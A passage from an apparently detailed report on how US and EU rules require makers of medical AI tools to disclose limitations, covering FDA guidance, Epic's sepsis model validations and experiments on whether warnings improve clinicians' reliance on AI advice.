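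A European annex to the 2012 edition of ISO 14971 went further and told manufacturers not to count information given to users as reducing risk at all. EU law at the time required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, which are the risks left after every control. By the annex's reasoning, telling users about them therefore could not itself be a control. The 2017 regulation lists information for safety among the control measures, so a manufacturer can arguably count it as reducing risk somewhat, but only after reducing the risk by other means as far as possible.

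This order is hard to apply to a system whose main safeguard is an informed user. The maker of the scan-reading tool knows about blur, so before relying on a warning in the manual, it should first consider training the tool on more blurred scans or making it refuse them, and then adding an on-screen message. The six misses on sharp scans are harder to address because the maker doesn't know what causes them. It can't remove the cause, and it has no signal that could trigger an alarm. The radiologist is the only safeguard left, and because she isn't part of the device, the maker can influence her mainly through information and training, the weakest kind of control.

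The order does not prohibit such a product. Under the EU regulation, the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits, and a tool that finds many bleeds doctors would otherwise miss may well pass. But a manufacturer that relies on the user should be able to show why nothing stronger would work, and should not assume in its calculations that the user catches every error the manual warns about.

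Article 9 of the AI Act sets nearly the same order and puts the information required by Article 13 last. Human oversight under Article 14 can belong to more than one level, because the provider can build it into the system or leave it to the deployer.

### What the FDA wants AI labelling to contain

The general US rules do not mention training data or error rates. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that suggests how manufacturers could meet those rules. It reasoned that a practitioner may need to know, for example, what data a model learned from, because this affects how well she can expect it to perform. According to the draft, the labelling should cover:

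- the fact that the device uses AI, and how AI serves its purpose;
- the model's inputs, including compatible equipment and any preparation the data needs;
- the meaning of the output and how to use it;
- the intended degree of automation;
- the data behind the model's development and testing, including sources, sites and sample sizes;
- performance, with confidence intervals, and how it differs between important subgroups;
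- all known limitations;
- how to monitor performance, where safe use depends on the user doing so.

The draft is firmer about subgroups than the AI Act, which requires information on performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The FDA considers it generally appropriate to break results down by patient characteristics, by site and by the equipment that collected the data. The confidence intervals matter most for small groups. Suppose a tool finds 900 of 1,000 bleeds in adults and 18 of 20 in children. Its sensitivity is 90 per cent in both groups, and a doctor who saw only that figure would trust the tool equally with both. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 92 per cent for adults and about 70 to 97 per cent for children.

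Some limitations deserve a mention even if they are too minor for a formal warning. In the FDA's example, the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The doctor needs to remember this only when the model suggests that rare form as a diagnosis, so she can tell from the output when the limitation applies, which is harder with most limitations.

The FDA also recommends placing important information throughout the user interface so that people see it when and where they need it. The draft treats missing or unclear information as itself a risk, partly because it can keep users from telling whether a device is performing as expected. For instance, if a hospital can adjust a tool's alert threshold, users should be able to see the current setting. A radiologist who thinks the tool flags every faint shadow, when a colleague has set it to flag only obvious bleeds,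 will trust an unflagged scan too much. Aviation rules address the same problem by requiring an autopilot's behaviour to be unambiguous.

Manufacturers can present the main facts in a model card, a standard summary of matters such as the model's intended use, its users and the evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA provides an example but does not require the format. A card would make products easier to compare but would have to omit much of the detail listed above.

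The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for the following twelve months. Even the final version would only make recommendations. The binding requirement would still be that practitioners can use the device safely.

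### When an informed clinician keeps the regulator out

These labelling rules apply only to products that are legally devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from that category. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software is excluded if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
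- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to enable her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The last of these, the review condition, concerns what the overseer can know. The AI Act and the aviation rules make this one of the requirements for regulated products, while under the Cures Act it can determine whether the FDA regulates a product at all.

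The scan-reading tool can't use the exclusion because it analyses images, no matter how well it explains its results. A program that analyses the radiologist's written report might qualify. The exclusion never covers software for patients or their carers, so Congress relied on users' professional knowledge, as the prescription rule does. But the FDA defines health care professionals broadly, including dentists, social workers and physical therapists.

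The FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by identifying the intended users and patients, describing the inputs and their required quality, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also give relevant facts about the patient and point out anything unknown, such as a missing test result. Developers may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations.

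Two of the FDA's examples, one for cancer and one for depression, are almost the same program. Both use a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, and both produce a prioritised list of treatments. Only the depression program is a device, because it lacks three things the cancer program gives the doctor: the full study reports, the studies that best match the patient and the drugs' warnings. Its developer could apparently escape regulation by adding that information, without changing the program's recommendations.

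In another example, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram is still a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, and doesn't say whether the training and test data were independent or identify the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

This gives developers a commercial reason to inform clinicians, which the AI Act and the aviation rules largely lack. Commentary in the National Law Review advises those who want to stay outside device regulation to invest "above all" in transparent labelling and interfaces. But developers do not have to submit excluded software to the FDA before selling it, so the agency does not check that the explanations are accurate or that doctors can follow them. Congress still allows the government to bring a product back under device law,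 after notice and comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The case for the exclusion is that doctors already use textbooks, guidelines and colleagues' advice that no device regulator has approved. If a doctor can see why a program recommends a drug and can judge the reasons herself, the program is not very different from a textbook. This argument works well for software that applies a published guideline. If the software recommends a drug for patients with kidney failure, a doctor who reviews the basis for the recommendation can find an error in her own patient's case, such as the use of a laboratory result from before the patient's transplant.

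It works less well for a statistical model that combines 200 variables. The doctor can read how the developer built the model and how it performed on various groups, but this information covers only the model's general limitations. She can learn a little more about her own patient from a list of the most influential variables. She still can't repeat the calculation to check whether the model has weighed them correctly, which is what she would need to know.

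The statute also refers to what the software is intended to enable, whether or not anyone does the review, so a doctor who never opens the study reports does not turn the cancer program into a device. The AI Act's phrase "are enabled" also leaves doubt about whether people must use the means they are given, but under that Act the product remains regulated.

EU law has no equivalent exclusion. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, that software using a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA's guidance gives drug-interaction alerts as an example of software that is not a medical device, provided the doctor can review the basis for the alerts.

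### How the FDA changed its reading

The FDA published a strict reading of the exclusion in 2022 and replaced it with a looser one on 6 January 2026. The statutory framework did not change (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two readings condition by condition.

| Question | 2022 | January 2026 |
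|---|---|---|
| Which patient information may excluded software use? | The kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| What if it gives a single recommendation? | It is a device | It is still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
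| What if it gives a risk score? | It is a device | The FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores |
| How much must the developer explain? | The algorithm's logic, data and testing, in detail | A summary suited to the user, with the most important information first |
| Why do urgency and automation matter? | The software may direct the clinician instead of advising her | She may be unable to review the basis |

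Gonzalez and Newberger describe the 2022 disclosure requirements as "virtually impossible to meet". Developers couldn't tell how to explain an algorithm adequately without revealing trade secrets. The treatment of single recommendations could also produce odd results, since if only one antibiotic suited a patient, a developer could apparently improve its regulatory position by listing worse ones beside it.

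In 2022 the FDA justified its caution by arguing that people who receive a single answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information. A doctor can approve a single recommendation with one click, without comparing options as she would have to when choosing from a list. The 2026 guidance removes that argument but still warns about automation bias.

The shorter disclosures are easier to defend because a doctor with ten minutes per patient may learn more from three well-chosen facts than from a forty-page technical description. The FDA still recommends describing the test results and any groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. The risk is that developers decide which facts matter most, and without a review before sale, they may be the only ones who check that choice.

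Several objections concern the scope of the FDA's change and how the agency made it. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that hasn't been properly validated can mislead doctors. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment. Stowe (2026), in *Regulatory must reads*, similarly criticizes the agency's wider use of this route in early 2026, arguing that uncertainty often follows when an agency bypasses consultation. Enforcement discretion adds to the uncertainty because the FDA can withdraw it.

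In the FDA's examples, the agency will not enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The guidance does not settle how the FDA will treat predictions a week or a month ahead. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision is "time-critical", and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many areas of health care.

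The FDA has a sound reason for the time limit. It reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so further explanation can't satisfy the review condition. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if its documentation is excellent. In terms of the five steps, the FDA recognises that delivering understandable information isn't enough if the clinician can't use it when she has to decide.

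But the FDA considers how urgent a decision is, not how busy the person making it is. In its examples of excluded software, it states that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A doctor with thirty appointments in a day may have no more time to read a study than a doctor in an emergency department. Boeing's three-second assumption about pilots was also an expectation about users that shaped how strictly a regulator examined a product. The FDA does say that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the review condition.

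Generative AI makes the condition harder to apply, because a language model can write a persuasive justification that does not describe how it reached its answer. The FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on how to regulate devices that use such models. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the approach in the FDA's discussion paper would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing views.

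Some hospitals build their own models, so the developer and the overseer work for the same institution. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

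### Source attributes in health records

Another US rule covered predictive tools whether or not the FDA treated them as devices. The federal health-technology office, ONC, certifies electronic health-record software, which nearly all US hospitals use. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools that its developer supplied. These were 31 plain-language items, including the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, inputs, fairness checks, testing on outside data, performance and update schedule.

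The rule had gaps. It required access to the attributes only for a limited set of identified users, who might be a hospital's data specialists and not the doctor reading the prediction. For some items, such as testing on outside data, the developer could state that no information was available. That answer helps a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, since it suggests that the tool may not have been tested on patients like its own, but it does little for a doctor who never sees it. For tools from other companies, the software had to let users record the attributes, but the rule did not require those companies to supply them.

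In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source-attribute requirements as part of HTI-5, a package of deregulatory changes. If few clinicians open the information, removing it would change little in patient care and would save developers maintenance costs. Hospital committees would lose more, because a common set of questions helps them compare products and notice missing answers. The proposal came two weeks before the FDA loosened its interpretation of the decision-support exclusion. Without source attributes, federal rules would give the developer of an excluded tool little reason to disclose more than the review condition requires.

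### Would Article 14 still apply to medical devices?

In the EU, a scan-reading tool that needs assessment by an outside body is due to come under the AI Act's high-risk duties in August 2028, in addition to device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's Annex I that already covers aircraft, so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements. The July 2026 amendments to the Act made this move for machinery but not for medical devices.

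Under the proposal, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind device manufacturers directly. The Commission could bring their requirements into device law through later rules, as in aviation. Until then, manufacturers would follow the Medical Device Regulation alone. Losing Article 13 would matter less, because the regulation already requires instructions on performance, limitations and residual risks that are clear to the user.

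Device law has no close equivalent to Article 14. The Medical Device Regulation does not mention automation bias and contains no general duty to let a user disregard or reverse a program's output. It does require manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error and to assess foreseeable misuse. A regulator could treat a radiologist's habit of accepting every result as use error or foreseeable misuse, but a manufacturer might reply that she used the tool as instructed.

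The proposed revision would also free hospitals from their duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to choose suitable overseers. The Medical Device Regulation mainly binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, so whether the radiologist had the training and time to oversee the tool would depend on national law and her employer. The Commission's new power under Article 2(13) of the AI Act is narrower because it leaves the Article 26 duty in place.

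## Does the disclosed information match how the system performs in use?

A maker can disclose only what it knows, which depends on what it chose to measure. A company that tested its scan-reading tool in two teaching hospitals can report the results accurately and still not know how the tool performs in a rural clinic. Researchers have studied this problem by auditing what makers publish and by retesting products in the hospitals that use them.

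### What makers of AI devices publish

By October 2026 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 authorisations, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then usually publishes a summary of the evidence, often written by the manufacturer. Auditors typically record whether each summary contains items such as sample size or accuracy.

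*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 24 per cent of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity (how often it flags patients who have the condition), and 22 per cent gave its specificity (how often it does not flag patients who don't have the condition). Fewer than 5 per cent described the study population's demographics, about 9 per cent gave results for subgroups, and 6 per cent mentioned any potential health risk, such as an algorithmic error.

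Summaries for newer devices contain somewhat more. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) checked all 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 32 per cent of summaries reported sensitivity and 15.5 per cent reported patients' race or ethnicity. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20 per cent to over half, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of reusing old records, stayed at about 10 per cent. But Lin and colleagues found safety assessment results for 37 per cent of devices cleared before 2021 and only 13 per cent of later ones.

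Evidence that a device improves patients' health is scarcer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The title overstates the result because the researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, and would have missed any that the manufacturer had not linked there.

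Public information in Europe is also limited. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues used 55 questions to assess the public documents on 14 radiology products, and gave each answer a full point, half a point or nothing. The median score was 29 per cent, and scores ranged from 6 to 61 per cent. Only four products came with caveats about particular demographic groups. The researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so they may have overlooked some information.

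All these audits relied on public documents, and none examined the full labelling that users receive, so a radiologist may have a manual with error rates that the public summary omits. Regulators can also see more than the public. Under the AI Act, for example, the outside bodies that assess medical AI will have access to training and test data where relevant, as *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (2026) explains.

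A sparse summary doesn't prove that a device was poorly tested, either. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, two researchers who have worked on FDA-cleared devices, suspect that nearly all AI tools that take measurements from scans have been tested on real clinical data, even when their summaries don't mention it (reported in Carey, *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*). They may well be right, but a hospital choosing between two products can't compare tests that neither maker has published.

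### The Epic sepsis model

Even a published performance figure may not hold in another hospital. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health-record software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported.

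According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 sepsis cases, it would raise alerts in 180 stays and catch about 23 of the cases, so about one alert in eight would be correct. Alerts on 180 stays chosen at random would catch about 13 cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis, so Epic had not necessarily miscalculated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders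 antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that raises its score afterwards can look accurate without giving her new information. An accuracy figure helps an overseer only if she also knows how the maker defined a correct prediction, including when it had to be made.

The original model's results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) lists AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A newer review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones that predict unplanned readmission and missed appointments. It concluded that Epic's models performed less well and less consistently in use than in the company's own figures.

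### How a correct figure can mislead

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and both figures are correct in every hospital. The share of its alerts that are right still depends on how common the condition is. If p is the proportion of patients who have it, that share is

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
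|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Unflagged patients who have the condition | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |

An overseer who reads "90 per cent" in the manual may assume that nine alerts in ten are right. In the hospital where the condition is rare, five alerts in six are false. She would also distrust the tool's negative results too much, since they are more reliable there than in the other hospital.

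The maker could report the share of alerts that are correct, but that figure depends on how many of the patients in its test have the condition. If half of them had it, the same tool would be right in 90 per cent of its alerts. Lin and colleagues found this measure in only 6 per cent of summaries. For it to be useful, the manual would have to give the figure for several rates of disease, and the hospital would have to tell staff which rate applies to their patients, because a radiologist can't work that out from a scan.

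### One model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting, write that Epic told them it had measured AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

The researchers then tested the model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the four systems, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

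| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

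Overall, Epic's figures were about right, and the new version outperformed the old one in every health system. But performance varied between health systems in ways that matter to an overseer. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and still considered a score of 20 low would ignore patients above Michigan's threshold.

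The last row of the table reflects a limitation that the developer had disclosed. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a patient's stay if no complete blood count is available. Staff can use this warning because they can see whether they have that result. How much the limitation matters depends on how quickly the laboratory works. In Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score.

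The choice of what to count also changes the result. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted individual scores above the threshold, sepsis followed within four hours in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases. A manual that gave only the rates in the table would be accurate, but a nurse couldn't use it to judge whether a particular patient is about to become seriously ill.

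A hospital can get its own figures by testing the model on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend, but many do not. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one survey in which 47 per cent of hospitals did not assess accuracy, and another in which 71 per cent of hospitals that had adopted AI did assess it.

US hospitals will also have less to compare their results with. Since January 2025, the source-attributes rule had covered performance figures for tools such as sepsis alerts, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026, ONC finalized its HTI-5 proposal and abolished these "model cards", according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had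 planned, but it kept this change. At the proposal stage, it argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, the law firm Reed Smith reports. The sepsis results give that argument some support, since none of the four systems could have used Epic's own AUCs to decide where to set its threshold. But a hospital with a much lower AUC could have seen from Epic's figures that something was wrong.

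### What changes after release

A figure that is correct at the time of sale can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. If a clinic buys the tool in the worked example for patients with symptoms and later uses it to screen healthy people, the share of correct alerts may fall from 69 to 16 per cent. Makers sometimes encourage wider uses. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised with capabilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared.

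Performance can also drift as patients, equipment or clinical habits change, and the tool itself can make this drift hard to measure. The sepsis study counted a patient as a case only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs showed signs of failing. An alert may prompt a nurse to order both, so a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition counts as a correct prediction, and the model looks better than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. They note that the general problem has no standard solution.

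Manufacturers deliberately change the software through updates. Under FDA guidance from 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. About 17 per cent of the devices that Almarie and colleagues examined had such a plan. This allows faster improvements, but if an update to the scan-reading tool fixes its trouble with blur and makes it slightly worse on sharp scans, a radiologist who has not heard about the update will keep re-reading the blurred ones.

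Lotter told Carey that makers publicly disclose less data when they modify a device and submit it again. Hospitals don't all update at the same time. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using Epic's new sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the old one. A doctor who looks up the latest accuracy figures may therefore be reading about a version her hospital doesn't have.

### Who has to pass on later discoveries

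Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 20 requires the provider to inform deployers only if it has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act.

A newly discovered weakness is not always a breach, and the text of Article 13 does not settle whether a provider must disclose one it finds after the sale. Suppose a provider learns, a year after selling a tool, that it misses bleeds in scans from one brand of scanner. The best argument for a duty to tell hospitals is that Article 13 requires the instructions to be "complete" and "correct", and they no longer are. The provider could reply that they were complete when it sold the system, and that Article 13 requires nothing more.

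Device law in the EU is clearer. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to use what they learn after sale to update the instructions and labelling. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and they sometimes recall devices because of faulty information. Lin and colleagues, for example, list a recall for missing precautionary statements.

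Aviation authorities can act faster and more directly. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new text in the flight manual of every 737 MAX under its authority. But it had a crash to investigate and flight recorders that showed what the aeroplane had done, whereas an AI tool's mistake may leave no such trace. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 95 per cent of the devices they studied, which could mean that the devices were safe or that nobody recognised the errors. Users do report some wrong answers, and an incorrect or imprecise result was the most common type of problem in the 1,841 reports that Li and colleagues analysed. But such reports leave out errors that nobody notices, such as a missed bleed that no one finds later.

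### Models with no fixed purpose

A maker can state a sensitivity only for a tool that detects something specific. A general-purpose language model has no such task until someone gives it one. Its maker can measure how many medical exam questions it answers correctly, but a hospital may use it to shorten discharge letters, where the dangerous errors are omissions.

The AI Act divides the duty to disclose limitations between providers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them. Article 53 requires the providers to give these companies information about the model's capabilities and limitations. A company that uses the model in a high-risk system must then write the Article 13 instructions for its own product. This can work well when the product has a narrow task. For example, a company that sells a tool for writing discharge letters could test it on 1,000 letters, find that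 10 of them omit a drug, and tell doctors to compare each letter with the medication list. That warning is valid only until the company changes the model or the instructions it gives the model, so each change calls for a new test.

The FDA has considered a similar approach. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a plan to test a device in the configuration users will receive, on ten elements including safety and clinical proficiency. Clinical confirmation would follow, for example by running the device alongside normal care without letting it affect decisions, but not every device would need a prospective study.

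Makers of generative tools seem to disclose very little. The best comparison comes from veterinary medicine, where *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (2026) scored commercial products on their public documentation. Imaging tools averaged 13.1 per cent, while generative and ambient tools, such as programs that draft notes from a recorded consultation, averaged 1.8 per cent. Only 2 per cent of the generative vendors reported accuracy figures, against 37 per cent of the imaging vendors. Part of the gap may come from scoring products on measures such as sensitivity, which is a poor measure of a drafted note. But a maker could still count how many notes contain a finding that nobody mentioned in the consultation.

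No test of this kind fully covers a tool that accepts any question. If a doctor asks the letter-writing tool for a drug dose, she can't use the omission rate for letters to judge whether the dose is right. The company can warn doctors against such questions or block them. If it does neither, it has to predict what doctors will ask before it can measure how often the answers are wrong.

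## Do people who are told about a system's limits act on them?

Duties to disclose a system's limits are based on the assumption that overseers who know the limits will make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and varying what else they receive, such as a warning, an explanation or training. In most of these experiments, the extra information changed how much people relied on the advice more than it helped them tell good advice from bad.

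People over-rely on a system when they accept its incorrect advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal, appropriate reliance, as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. An experiment that counts only over-reliance can't measure appropriate reliance, because a participant who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.

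### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, with advice to check important information. The warning made almost no difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with it and 15.3 per cent without it.

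The result is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students gave the advice about half as much weight as people do in comparable studies, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were also defensible in every case, so the trial couldn't show whether a warning helps people spot wrong advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people recruited online to solve two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was wrong about half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

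On the logic questions, the reminder seemed to help. Among participants whose first answer differed from the advice, 71 per cent followed correct advice with the reminder, compared with 66 per cent without it, and 56 per cent rejected wrong advice with the reminder, compared with 44 per cent without it. The improvement was statistically significant on a measure that combines the two. The reminder did not significantly improve this measure on the jars, or the accuracy of final answers on either task. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see it every day may learn to ignore it.

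The results may differ because a participant can check a logic question by rereading it, while rereading could not settle the medical students' ambiguous cases.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies on chatbots and similar tools in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They also note that most studies record only whether people relied on an answer. A user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error, and a warning can only help the user doubt it.

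### Naming the weakness

A more specific disclosure tells people how a particular system goes wrong. The European Commission's research centre tested such a disclosure on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well at the sums or repaid more.

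One group chose among applicants without help. Another had recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had recommendations from a program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed a plus or minus beside each of an applicant's characteristics, so participants could see when being a woman had lowered an applicant's grade. Few overseers can see a system's failure this clearly in the case they are deciding.

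Participants followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without a program slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no preference, and those who used the discriminatory one were biased against women.

The participants often went against the program's recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that people chose an applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the program had graded that applicant two levels higher, which they describe as algorithm aversion. The program shifted the group's choices towards men, although most participants paid it little attention.

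The experiment also can't show what the disclosure achieved, because no group used the discriminatory program without it. Without the disclosure, participants might have followed the program more often. They had a financial reason to follow it, since most would have earned more by accepting either program's recommendations than they did by choosing for themselves. In interviews, 13 of them generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

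Information about weak spots worked better in an earlier study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which 225 online workers had to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Those with AI help were told that the AI was 90 per cent accurate overall. But 10 of the 30 items came from categories in which it was much less accurate, and one group saw the AI's accuracy for the category next to each of those items.

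These descriptions could significantly improve the joint accuracy of person and AI. People corrected more of the AI's errors in the weak categories and relied on it more elsewhere, where it was usually right. The gain was not universal and depended on whether people would have noticed the errors anyway, and on whether they could find the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. Each combination of task and condition had only 25 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

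Cabrera and colleagues showed each description only on the items it applied to, so participants didn't have to remember it or recognise the category themselves, as they would have with a manual.

### Explaining each output

An explanation could show an overseer faulty reasoning, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that combined several types of data and was right in 75 per cent of trials. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw an explanation, separate advice based on each type of data, or both.

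| | Overall advice only | With separate advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was correct | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right choice overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

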